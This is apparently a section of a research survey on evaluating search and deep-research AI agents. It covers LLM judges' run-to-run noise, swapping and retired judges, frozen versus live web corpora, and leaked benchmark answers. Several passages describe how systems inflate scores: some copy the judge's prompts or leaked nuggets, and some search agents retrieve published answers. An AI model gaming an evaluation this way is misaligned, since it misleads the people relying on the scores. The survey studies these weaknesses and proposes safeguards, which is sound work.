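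The main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs of runs in which the verdicts differ. If a judge prefers answer A in seven of ten runs and answer B in the other three, the verdicts differ in 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs, so the flip rate for that comparison is 47 percent.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard (%) | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Average mark, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94 | 5.29 | 9.58 |
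| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16 | 9.71 | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57 | Not completed | 7.64 |

Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5 percent of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the rest, which were presumably close calls, two runs disagreed roughly 40 percent of the time.

Most of this noise averaged out in the rankings. The top five models in Gemini's rankings were the same in every run, but Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs because models with similar scores swapped places. Similarly, when stored answers were regraded for *DR Tulu*, GPT-4.1's totals moved by at most a little over one point.

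Ayyagari did not establish why the verdicts vary. One possible cause is that cloud providers process requests in batches, so rounding can differ slightly depending on what other customers send at the same time. All the judges ran on one cloud platform, which may sometimes have returned a saved response instead of a new one. The true flip rates could therefore be higher, and Haiku may be less steady than it looks.

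Repeated judging does not remove the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions. When Gemini ranked ten models on Arena-Hard, six of the nine pairs of adjacent models were too close to separate statistically, and there were still six after Ayyagari removed the variation between runs from the calculation. For a judge this consistent, grading more questions would help separate close systems more than grading the same ones again.

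### Replacing one judge with another

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, measured how much scores vary within and between judges. Its usual judge, GPT-4o mini, scored 200 outputs per task ten times. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 then also scored a set of 200 outputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o mini's repeated scores for the same output had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the measure. Between the three judges, it was 0.100 to 0.221, or two to four times as large.

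Some of the difference comes from how strict the judges are. On faithfulness, or whether an answer keeps to the supplied text, Mistral Large 3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. GPT-4o mini rejected answers unless the text stated a causal link explicitly, whereas Llama accepted reasonable inferences. For example, if a source reports that a factory closed in May and that local unemployment rose in June, a strict judge would reject the statement that the closure raised unemployment, and a lenient one might accept it.

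Running one judge many times cannot correct for this. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-4o mini's average faithfulness score was only 0.014 wide, less than a fifth of the gap between the two judges.

The judges differed in more than strictness, because they often ranked the outputs differently, with average rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.68. Agreement on the scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.42 to 0.68. Only factual correctness for answers to questions reached the conventional minimum of 0.67. Factual correctness reached only 0.55 for summaries, which leave more room for interpretation. These figures are for single outputs, and average scores for whole systems could agree better, as they did at TREC.

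BrowseComp-Plus, where the judge only compares a short answer with the correct one, is much less sensitive to the choice of judge. Tevatron's results file gives scores from both GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B for 47 entries. Qwen3-32B scored 43 of them higher, but never by more than 2.4 points. Entries with very close scores can still change rank. With the dense retriever, Kimi K2 beats gpt-oss-20B by three questions when Qwen3-32B is the judge (35.4 to 35.1 percent) and loses by three when GPT-4.1 is (34.2 to 34.6 percent).

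Ayyagari's judges had no reference answer, and their rankings differed more. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 ranked about 13 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders (tau 0.42). Some of this disagreement may be due to a length limit that cut off about 13 percent of the answers, since judges may differ in how they treat unfinished answers. On AlpacaEval 2, where few answers were cut off, tau was at least 0.87 for every pair of judges.

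Even replacing a judge with a newer version of the same model can change the ranking. On Arena-Hard, rankings from two runs of Sonnet 4.5 had an average tau of 0.90, compared with 0.78 between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. A team that upgrades its judge should therefore expect some ranking changes that don't reflect differences in the systems.

### Judges that providers retire

Teams often have no choice about replacing a judge. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one became unavailable during the study. The retirement dates in this table come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, as it stood in April 2026 for the first model and in November 2026 for the others.

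| Model | Role in evaluation | Shutdown | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Wrote the claims for ALCE's ELI5 questions | 4 January 2024 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |
| GPT-4.1 | Original judge for BrowseComp-Plus; matched answers to nuggets at TREC 2025 | 14 January 2027 | gpt-6-luna |
| GPT-4o | Judged nuggets and citations at TREC 2024 | 14 January 2027 | gpt-6-luna |
| GPT-4o mini | Judge for MÖVE | 14 January 2027 | gpt-6-luna |

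ALCE's claims are already stored, so a later team needs a substitute for text-davinci-003 only if it wants to add questions. In 2023, OpenAI recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which it had trained in a similar way, but that model was due to shut down on 28 September 2026. Its suggested replacements, gpt-5-mini and gpt-4.1-mini, will shut down in December 2026 and January 2027. A team that followed each recommendation would be using its fourth model within about three years. It would also need to generate claims for some of the old questions with each new model, to check that the new claims are about as hard to satisfy as the originals.

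GPT-4.1's retirement matters more because a judge has to be run on every new answer. OpenAI announced the retirement on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, and says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. For most teams, the practical substitute on BrowseComp-Plus is Qwen3-32B, the leaderboard's newer judge.

Researchers who have published only GPT-4.1 scores can have the new judge grade the same answers if they saved them. The leaderboard's submission format asks for a verdict on each question but not the answer, so nobody could regrade an entry from the submission file alone.

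Downloadable judges avoid the problem because anyone can store a copy. They include Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS 120B (which judged citations at TREC 2025) and the TRUE entailment model that ALCE uses. A team that runs the model itself can also keep the software and batch size constant, which it cannot do through a provider's API. This should remove much of the variation between runs, but the judge will keep making the same mistakes.

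### Rewards for resembling the judge

A judge can also be perfectly repeatable and still reward the wrong thing. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem because both require predicting whether a document is relevant. Using a model's predictions as the answer key therefore measures how closely other systems resemble that model. It also limits the scores of better systems, which lose credit for returning useful pages that the model wrongly rejected.

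In 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues scored TREC runs by treating documents picked at random from the pool as relevant. The best systems scored like the worst. Aslam and Savell later explained that random selection favoured documents that many systems had returned, so the scores measured popularity. The best systems scored poorly because they found relevant documents that the others had missed.

Evaluation becomes circular if developers build the judge into their systems. A search system could use the judge to grade its top passages and then sort them by those grades. If the same grades are then used to evaluate the system, the order of those passages will count as perfect whether or not they are useful.

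The organisers of the TREC 2024 RAG track had used UMBRELA, a program in which a language model grades the relevance of passages. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) re-sorted every retrieval run from the track by UMBRELA's grades, then scored the new runs against those same grades and against the assessors' judgments. The table shows how well the two resulting rankings of systems agreed.

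| Kendall's tau | Original runs | Runs re-sorted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 systems | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 systems | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 systems | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five re-sorted systems, tau was −0.40, so seven of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. UMBRELA's grades also greatly inflated scores on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with those grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the assessors' judgments.

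The inflated scores are the strongest part of this evidence. The drop in tau likely has at least one other cause, because sorting every run by the same grades makes the systems more alike and so harder to rank with any judge. The assessors had also judged only 27 questions, and agreement among the top systems was already poor before the re-sorting.

The experiment is an extreme case because it used the exact grades from the evaluation, but a real entry shows that a system can benefit without them. Clarke's team pooled results from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade and compare the passages, using a different published prompt. Their entry came fifth in the automatic ranking and 28th in the manual one.

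The same can happen with written reports. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built Crucible, a system that drafts its own nuggets, finds sentences that answer them and assembles a report with citations. They tested it on 19 report requests from a TREC track whose assessors had written the nuggets without help from a language model. One version of Crucible ran the judge's own prompts on each sentence and discarded the sentences that failed. Another used the assessors' nuggets instead of drafting its own. They found that leaking the judge's prompts or the assessors' nuggets to a system could produce near-perfect scores.

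Supplying the exact nuggets is again a worst case, but Crucible also generated some of them without help. For a report on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, it produced the assessors' question about how much a court had ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to pay Dewayne Johnson. Dietz and colleagues expect more overlap when a language model drafts the nuggets and people only edit them, which is how TREC produced most of its RAG nuggets in 2024 and 2025. A developer could therefore gain an unfair advantage without cheating, by planning reports with a model similar to the one that drafts the nuggets.

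ALCE's best-of-four system applied the same method to citations, and on one question set the automatic score rose nearly twice as much as the human ratings.

Researchers now treat this risk as well established. *Judging the Judges* (2025) released a collection of relevance judgments by language models, partly so that others could study such biases. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used eight re-ranking models as judges, on the grounds that re-ranking and judging relevance overlap, but warned that this could introduce circularity.

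### Replies to the objection

Defenders of LLM judges mostly point to results. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded from the TREC 2024 retrieval runs that UMBRELA's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments", because the two sets of judgments produced nearly the same ranking of systems. This is good evidence about the systems that took part, but weaker evidence about later systems, which may use the judge's methods. Clarke and Dietz designed their simulation to imitate such systems.

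Making a system more like the judge can also really improve it. The runs that Clarke and Dietz re-sorted also scored higher under the assessors' judgments. Another entry from Clarke's team used a language model to re-sort the track's baseline run, which moved it from ninth to fourth place in the manual ranking. Adding a good judge to a system may be exactly what users would want, but that judge can then no longer measure how much the system has improved.

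*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), an early discussion of circularity, predicted that judges would keep an advantage over the systems they score. Judges could be larger because speed matters less for them, several could work together, and they could have information that the systems lack, such as a list of nuggets. The size advantage has not lasted, since Qwen3-32B now grades search agents that run on much stronger models, but it has the correct answers, which the agents lack. Soboroff accepts that a judge with extra knowledge can produce a useful measurement.

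This seems the best reply, and it suggests that circularity matters most when a judge uses only information that competitors can obtain. UMBRELA was such a judge, so a competitor could copy its judgments. A judge that uses human-written nuggets is harder to copy, but only while the nuggets remain secret and hard to guess.

Human judges also make mistakes, and *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* notes that a test which treats their labels as correct could never show that a model judges better. Soboroff quotes a team at a commercial search engine that found its model's labels "more accurate than any third-party labeler, including staff". Dalerci and colleagues add that when people judge the faithfulness of summaries and do similar tasks, their agreement typically has an alpha between 0.4 and 0.7, about the same as for the LLM judges in the study. On the rechecked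 citations from TREC 2024, a third person sided with GPT-4o more often than with the assessor, which also supports the case for automatic judges.

The evidence that judges favour their own model's writing is mixed. Dalerci and colleagues found no significant bias of this kind, but they had only 40 outputs from each judge's own model and could have missed a small one. Of Ayyagari's four judges, only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above the open model Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, but the unfinished answers could also explain that. The case against systems that use the judge's method to select their output is much stronger.

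### Safeguards

The simplest precaution is to archive the judge, including the model's weights, the prompt, the required output format and any limit on the model's reasoning. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, about 24 percent of Gemini's verdicts were unreadable until the API enforced a fixed output format.

Publishing all this also makes the judge easier to exploit. Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation, with hidden nuggets or a judge that developers have not used. Blind evaluation conflicts with reproducibility only while a competition is running. Organisers can keep the nuggets and the final judge secret until teams have submitted their runs, then release everything and write new questions for the next round.

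Using several judges shows how much a result depends on the choice of judge. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models with an expected winner, based on factors such as price tier or model generation. With Gemini as the judge, the expected winner came first in all ten runs for 12 of the pairs. Across all the judges, it came first in every run for only eight pairs. Ayyagari recommends using at least two judges from different model families.

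Agreement between judges is weaker evidence that they are right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges from several companies on 5,003 decisions that people had also made. On all seven sets of answers with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. One judge, Jev, is a cheap model that returns probabilities instead of text. When Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected if their errors were independent.

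Some of these "errors" may come from mistakes in the human labels or from differences between the judges' and raters' instructions. But if three judges tend to make the same mistake, a majority vote will repeat it. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a stronger judge improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with ideal settings.

Repeated runs are mainly useful for measuring how noisy a judge is. Ayyagari recommends doing at least five and reporting the full set of scores so that others can calculate their own intervals. Five runs provide little evidence about any single answer. A system that loses a comparison in all five could still have a true chance of winning as high as about 45 percent. For a comparison of two systems, the interval should be for the difference between their scores on the same questions, and should account for variation in both the questions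 and the runs. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap makes too many pairs look tied.

None of these measures can reveal an error that all the judges share, so people still need to score some of the answers. If they score 400 answers and agree with a judge on 80 percent of them, the margin of error for the agreement rate is about four percentage points. With 100 answers, it is about eight. They should score the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, to avoid anchoring.

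Which answers people score matters as much as how many. Dietz and colleagues warn that a judge's scores may match human scores for older systems but fail on newer ones that use its methods. The human-scored sample should therefore include answers from the highest-scoring systems and from any that use a similar judge to select their output. Researchers should draw a new sample when such systems appear.

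## Studies that run the same systems on frozen and live search

A fixed corpus and an archived judge let another team reproduce a system's score, but that score may not predict how the system will perform on the live web. Running the same systems on frozen and live search tests this directly. In the studies that did so, large differences between systems mostly held in both settings, but absolute scores often changed and some small differences reversed.

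### Five systems in DeepResearchGym

Ning and colleagues ran five research systems on 1,000 questions twice, once with each system's usual commercial search API and once with the researchers' own frozen search service over ClueWeb22-B. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, counted how many key points each report covered or contradicted, using key points drawn from pages that Bing users had clicked. It counted how many claims had a citation and gave each cited claim full, half or no credit for how well the citation supported it. It also rated each report's clarity and insight out of 100.

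| Live / frozen | Key points covered (%) | Key points contradicted (%) | Support for cited claims (%) | Claims with a citation (%) | Clarity | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6 / 64.7 | 1.52 / 1.42 | 89.1 / 85.4 | 94.3 / 90.8 | 86.4 / 83.7 | 81.5 / 78.0 |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9 / 42.8 | 0.97 / 0.84 | 85.9 / 81.3 | 97.8 / 94.8 | 59.2 / 61.5 | 47.0 / 49.5 |
| HuggingFace DeepSearch | 33.0 / 35.2 | 0.81 / 1.35 | 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 57.5 / 58.3 | 48.0 / 52.4 |
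| Search-o1 | 28.9 / 29.9 | 0.34 / 0.38 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 29.4 / 30.3 | 36.8 / 37.9 |
| Search-R1 | 5.5 / 5.0 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9.5 / 9.1 | 11.9 / 11.2 |

The five systems rank in the same order on frozen and live search for clarity and insight. For key points covered, OpenDeepSearch and HuggingFace DeepSearch swap places, and the other nine pairs keep their order (tau 0.8). This much agreement is unlikely to be luck, because only five of the 120 possible orders either match a given order or differ from it by one swap of neighbours.

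This is also not a demanding test, because most of the systems score far apart. GPT-Researcher leads on key points covered by more than 20 points in both settings, and Search-R1, which writes short answers, is far behind. The only close pair was also the only one that swapped places. Those two systems were 0.1 points apart on live search and 7.6 points apart on the frozen service, so a developer choosing between them would have got quite different advice. The citation scores are weak evidence about ranking because only two of the five systems regularly cite anything.

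Four of the five systems covered more key points with the frozen service. This is probably because its corpus contains the pages that supplied the key points, some of which may have changed or disappeared on the live web.

Scores for single questions agreed less closely than the averages did. Coverage of key points was moderately to highly correlated between the two settings for the stronger systems, but citation support showed no clear pattern. Ning and colleagues explain that different search results can change both the claims a system makes and the sources it cites for them.

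Two commercial products, from Perplexity and OpenAI, ran only on live search because nobody outside those companies can replace their search engines. Perplexity's product covered 72.5 percent of the key points, the most of any system, and OpenAI's covered 40.0 percent. Frozen and live scores shouldn't be ranked together. OpenDeepSearch covered 42.8 percent on frozen search, which would put it ahead of OpenAI's product, but only 32.9 percent on live search.

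Ning and colleagues also had seven annotators, all co-authors of the paper, compare pairs of reports on 210 questions. Three annotators judged each pair without knowing which systems had written the reports. The annotators agreed well with one another (average kappa 0.87) and with the LLM judge (0.72 for key points and 0.84 to 0.89 for the other measures). This supports using the LLM judge, at least for systems that differ this much. But the annotators compared different systems, not the same system's frozen and live reports, so their agreement is not evidence that results from frozen search carry over to live search.

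### One model on stored and live results

In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to do research. In most tests, the search tool returned documents from a stored collection relevant to the tasks. They then reran one version of the model with Zhipu's live search API.

| Benchmark | Task | Stored | Live | Change |
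|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearchBench | Research reports | 39.9 | 31.7 | −8.2 |
| ResearchQA | Research questions with long answers | 72.6 | 65.8 | −6.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice, ten options | 78.0 | 73.8 | −4.2 |
| MMLU | Multiple choice, 57 subjects | 85.0 | 81.3 | −3.7 |
| LocalSearchBench | Questions about local businesses | 36.7 | 35.3 | −1.4 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 54.3 | 54.3 | 0.0 |

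The two largest drops are on the benchmarks that depend most on finding good documents. Mei and colleagues expected this because the stored collection contains highly relevant documents and live search is less predictable. The model can answer many GPQA questions without searching, so its unchanged score there is not evidence that the two kinds of search are equivalent.

Mei and colleagues describe the scores on all three multiple-choice tests as nearly identical, but two of them fell by about four points, more than the LocalSearchBench score did. Some of that drop may be noise, since the same model's MMLU score ranged from 80.0 to 85.0 when they changed the number of test questions.

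They also conclude that the "relative ranking" held, meaning the order of the benchmarks for one model. That order changes slightly, since DeepResearchBench ranks above LocalSearchBench with stored results and below it with live ones. However, the order matters little because the benchmarks use different scales.

What readers of a benchmark want to know is whether the order of the systems holds, and that takes at least two systems. If *c* is the change in a system's score when it moves to live search, then for systems A and B

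live gap = frozen gap + (*c*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>).

Rerunning one model gives only *c*<sub>A</sub>. The best competing model of similar size scored 39.8 on DeepResearchBench with stored results, almost the same as the model that Mei and colleagues reran. If the competing model lost five points on live search, it would finish about three points ahead of the rerun model, and if it lost eleven, it would finish about three behind. Nobody ran it on live search, so the live ranking is unknown.

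The model had also trained on stored search results, so it may have adapted to unusually clean documents. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found that agents trained on a static or simulated web consistently did worse than agents of the same size trained on the live web. Those agents also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

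### Frozen pages in Google's order

Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Bench* (a different benchmark from DeepResearchBench), tested more models. They gave 12 language models the same agent program and 89 research tasks, such as finding how many accounts Chess.com had closed in 2024. Each model did each task twice. The models ran both on the live web and on RetroSearch, a frozen search service that works as follows:

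1. It sends the agent's query to Google through Serper.
2. It looks for a saved copy of each result in its own database and in other archives.
3. It removes results that have no saved copy.
4. A language model writes new snippets from the saved text.
5. The agent receives the remaining results in the same format as Google's.

Bosse and colleagues report that the frozen agents performed comparably to the live ones. This is the broadest paired test of language models among these studies, but its design made agreement more likely. Both versions relied on Google's ranking, and all the runs took place within two months to limit differences between the saved and live pages. The result supports replacing live pages with recent copies, but it does not show that a different retriever or two-year-old copies would give similar scores.

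RetroSearch is also only partly reproducible. The text of a saved page stays the same, but Google may return different pages next year, or the same pages in a different order. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that the order of live results could leak information about which pages turned out to matter. They assume the effect is minimal but had not yet tested this.

### A method that helps in one setting and not in another

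Frozen benchmarks are often used to test ways of improving an agent, so it matters whether an improvement carries over even if the scores don't. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, studied one such method. As an agent works, the text of the pages it has read accumulates in the model's input. Masking replaces the older text with a placeholder and keeps only the results of the most recent steps. ("Stale" here means old tool output, not outdated pages.)

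They tested masking on BrowseComp-Plus with three retrievers, and on three other benchmarks with live Google results. The table lists the four models they ran in both settings. The BrowseComp-Plus figures are for the strongest retriever.

| Change in accuracy from masking (points) | BrowseComp-Plus, frozen | GAIA, live | xBench-DeepSearch, live | BrowseComp-ZH, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +10.8 | +1.9 | +3.0 | +3.4 |
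| Qwen3.5-9B | +8.1 | +4.8 | +7.0 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.1 | −4.8 | +8.0 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max | +3.8 | 0.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 |

The two small models gained in every test, so the basic finding carries over to live search, but the size of the gain does not. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that live search makes masking more harmful for strong models, citing GPT-OSS-120B's loss of 4.8 points on GAIA. The evidence for this is weak, because the percentages imply that GAIA had 103 questions, which makes the loss only five questions, and the same model gained eight points on another live benchmark.

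The questions also differ between the frozen and live tests, and BrowseComp-ZH is in Chinese. Without masking, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max led GPT-OSS-120B by 1.1 points on the frozen corpus and by 10.7 to 35.7 points on the live benchmarks. Live search might explain some of the wider lead, but so might the different questions. Running BrowseComp-Plus's questions on live search would separate the two effects.

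Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3.8 Max in two set-ups, and the frozen one led by more in breadth (15.5 points) than in depth (6.3 points). As in DeepResearchGym, the frozen corpus contained the material behind the scoring criteria, so a frozen coverage score is more likely to overstate than understate what a system would find on the live web.

### Questions that outlive their corpus

One of the questions in DeepResearchGym is "Why Have Used Car Prices Increased?" Ning and colleagues print GPT-Researcher's answer, a report that cites pages from April 2025. According to the report, prices had risen about 1 percent in a year, or $317 per car, mainly because of new tariffs. The answer key comes from pages that ClueWeb22 saved in 2022, so it cannot include tariffs imposed in 2025. A system could therefore lose credit for giving the current answer and get full marks for repeating the explanation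 from 2022.

The same set includes "Why is there a chip shortage" and "Why gas prices are so high". Once the shortage has ended or prices have fallen, a good answer would start by correcting the premise. An evaluator could avoid the problem by adding a date to each question, but real users rarely include one.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested 11 models on 335 new questions and on the older BrowseComp questions, with the same agent program and live search for both. Each new question depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built, such as a newly disclosed software vulnerability. Every model scored lower on the new questions, by 14 to 36 points. GPT-5.4 fell from 72.1 to 43.2 percent. People solved nearly the same share of both sets (31 and 30 percent), so the new questions do not seem to be harder to research.

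Without search, every model answered fewer than 2 percent of the new questions, compared with 20 to 44 percent of the older ones. An agent searching a corpus saved before those 90 days would also lack the facts it needed and would probably score close to zero. Scores on frozen search from 2025 therefore can't measure how an agent handles such questions.

*LiveBrowseComp* also concludes that scores on older questions no longer reliably predict how models rank, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the age of the questions affects scores. In its published scores, 10 of the 55 pairs of models change order between the old and new questions, and half of those involve a single model, DeepSeek v3.2. Eight pairs also change order between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, even though neither is new.

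A fixed corpus was still useful for explaining these results because researchers could delete pages from it, which they can't do with Google. They removed every page with supporting evidence from BrowseComp-Plus and let the agents search the rest. MiniMax M2.5 then answered 8.0 percent of the questions, compared with 44.5 percent without searching. Unhelpful results had apparently led it away from answers it could otherwise give.

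The sources needed to answer a question can also stop working. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, moved BrowseComp to a local collection of saved pages and found that some of the sources no longer worked. Agents based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 searched the open web for replacements, which made the questions answerable again. However, the repaired collection may favour pages that those two models find easily, just as the BrowseComp-Plus corpus may favour o3.

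### Spam, blocked sites and private rankings

A fixed corpus leaves out some of what makes live search difficult. ClueWeb22 was filtered to remove spam and low-quality pages, and FineWeb was also filtered for quality. An agent that accepts every claim it retrieves could do well on such a corpus and badly on the open web. Bosse and colleagues found failures of this kind in agents' records, such as accepting a figure from a social media post or a dubious market report.

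Including saved spam in a fixed corpus would be only a partial remedy. It would test whether a search system resists known tricks, but not the new ones that people can try when the old ones stop working.

Frozen and live search also differ in which pages an agent can find and open. When RetroSearch's own database has no copy of a page, it uses Common Crawl, whose crawler most news sites block. Bosse and colleagues say this can make current events harder to research. An agent could not find some well-known sources in a corpus built only from such an archive. On the live web, an agent may find an article in its search results, fail to open it and have to look elsewhere. An evaluation in which every listed page opens does not test whether the agent can recover from that failure.

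For anyone choosing a product, the largest omission from a frozen benchmark is the product's own index and ranking. Bosse and colleagues could not connect any of the 11 commercial products they tested to RetroSearch, so the products used the live web. They also had to skip about a quarter of the tasks, because those tasks required blocking pages that contained the answers. Their company, FutureSearch, later updated the leaderboard with newer models on a frozen snapshot, which made it easier to repeat. According to *A Guide for LLM-Assisted Web Research*, however, the update left out the commercial tools, which are the products most people use.

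### Dated and refreshed snapshots

Replacing the corpus at intervals keeps the documents fairly recent while leaving each edition repeatable. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025) scored the same retrieval systems on several dated snapshots to test how well the results hold across editions. For web search, the scores from March 2023 correlated at 0.954 with those from May and 0.965 with those from August. For scientific search, the correlation between two snapshots was only 0.708.

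A web snapshot that is a few months old may therefore be good enough for comparing retrievers. However, these scores measure document rankings, and written answers could go out of date faster. Refreshing the benchmark also makes scores from different editions hard to compare, since a higher score on a new edition may mean that the questions got easier. Comparing editions requires running some of the old systems on the new one, so their models must still be available.

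A corpus can instead grow during the test. *FutureSim* (2026) has agents forecast events using news articles from 141 sources. The agents start with 7.12 million articles, and another 244,000 arrive in date order over a simulated 88 days. They have to revise their views as news comes in, and another team can replay the same 88 days. However, the agents see only news from those sources.

Forecasting researchers have had to be strict about dates, because a page published after the event gives away the answer. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) argues that a small frozen snapshot avoids this problem but no longer resembles the web that agents use. Its system keeps live search and uses a language model to remove anything that is too recent or reveals the outcome. The agent can search freely, but the filter can miss some of this material, and a second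 team will get different results.

Even with a perfect filter on page content, the search ranking can reveal later events. If an agent uses a search engine in December to forecast an election as of March, a March article about a little-known candidate may rank first because that candidate won. *FutureSim* chose its own news collection after finding problems with the date filter in Brave's commercial API.

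*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) avoids both problems by saving search results before the outcome is known. Every two days, it records what four commercial search APIs return for questions still open on prediction markets, then replays the records once the events have happened. This preserves the original ranking and allows a fair comparison between search providers. But because the evidence is gathered under one fixed policy, the benchmark tests how well models use search results without testing how well they search.

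*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines a saved archive with screened live search. The first release has 287 questions, and a program can generate new ones for any past date. Agents can search beyond the archive, but those live results may change between runs. By contrast, the third edition of FutureSearch's forecasting benchmark has 2,386 questions and uses only a frozen web corpus.

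The remaining option is to run the systems on live search at the same time, so that changes in the search engine affect them all. Search companies do this with A/B tests, which show different versions to different users. Interleaving, a more sensitive method, mixes the results of two systems in one list and uses clicks to infer which results users prefer. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (2026) describes "living labs", in which academic search services let researchers test experimental systems on real users. These tests measure what people do with their own questions, but they require a working service with enough users, and nobody can repeat them under the same conditions.

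Researchers without a search service can approximate this by running a reference system beside every new one and reporting the difference in scores. An open model with saved weights is the best choice, because it will still be available years later. Changes in the search engine affect the difference only if they help or harm one system more than the other. If two systems get different verdicts on 30 percent of the questions, about 460 questions are enough to estimate the difference to within five points, not counting variation between runs. A team could develop its system on a fixed corpus and use a live sample of that size to check whether the main result holds.

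## Audits of leaked answers

An agent that searches the live web during a test may find the test's questions and answers. Many benchmarks are published with their answers, and people copy them to data-sharing sites, blogs and exam-preparation pages. An agent that opens one of these pages can copy the answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this search-time contamination. Training-data contamination happens earlier, when a developer trains a model on text that includes the benchmark, so the model may have learned the answers before the test begins.

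A fixed corpus can prevent search-time contamination because the agent can read only the saved pages. Organisers still have to screen those pages if they saved them after the questions came out. ClueWeb22 dates from 2022, so it cannot contain a copy of BrowseComp, which came out in 2025, but the BrowseComp-Plus corpus could.

Fixing the corpus does not keep benchmark answers out of training data, and it may make such leaks more likely. Chen and colleagues released all the data for BrowseComp-Plus, so a developer who collects it for training gets the questions, answers and supporting pages. ClimbMix carries a different risk because it is a training collection, and some models may have been trained on it before they search it.

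### What a leak adds to a score

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on public question sets and checked whether they had retrieved copies of the questions from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents did so for about 3.4 percent of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult questions written by experts. They also did so for about 1 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 2 to 4 percent of those in GPQA.

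On HLE, one agent's accuracy was more than 20 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the clean ones. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. The second comparison is better evidence because it uses the same questions with and without the leak.

The effect on the total score depends on how many questions leaked. If *p* is the share of contaminated questions, *a* is the agent's accuracy on them with the leak and *b* is its accuracy on them without it, then

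inflation = *p*(*a* − *b*).

For HLE, this gives roughly 0.034 × 15, or half a point. That is small, but Han and colleagues note that only 2.2 points separated OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on HLE.

Suppose an agent takes a test of 1,000 questions, finds leaked answers to 100 and gets 95 of those right. It also gets 540 of the 900 clean questions right, so its score is 63.5 percent. If it would have answered 60 of the leaked questions correctly without help, its score should have been 60 percent, so the leak inflated it by 3.5 points. But if the leaked questions were harder and it would have answered only 40 correctly, its score should have been 58 percent. Dropping the leaked questions gives 60 percent in both cases, so rerunning them without the leaked answers is the better correction.

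### Six medical question sets

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked well beyond Hugging Face. They chose medical questions because exam questions of this kind circulate widely on study sites and forums. Their main agent was Tongyi Deep Research, an open system that records its searches, the pages it opens and its reasoning. They looked for three kinds of leak:

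- Benchmark metadata leakage, where the search results include the address of a site that may host the benchmark or exam questions. A program compares each address with a list of patterns.
- Question-context leakage, where a page contains the question's wording or source passage but not the answer. A program measures the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share.
- Explicit answer leakage, where a page contains both the question and its correct answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, makes this judgment.

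Human reviewers agreed with about 95 percent of the explicit leaks detected on MedQA. On 160 questions from Medbullets, they agreed with all the detected leaks but found that the method had missed one in six explicit leaks. The one-in-six figure is based on at most 12 leaks, since the method detected only ten explicit leaks in the whole Medbullets set.

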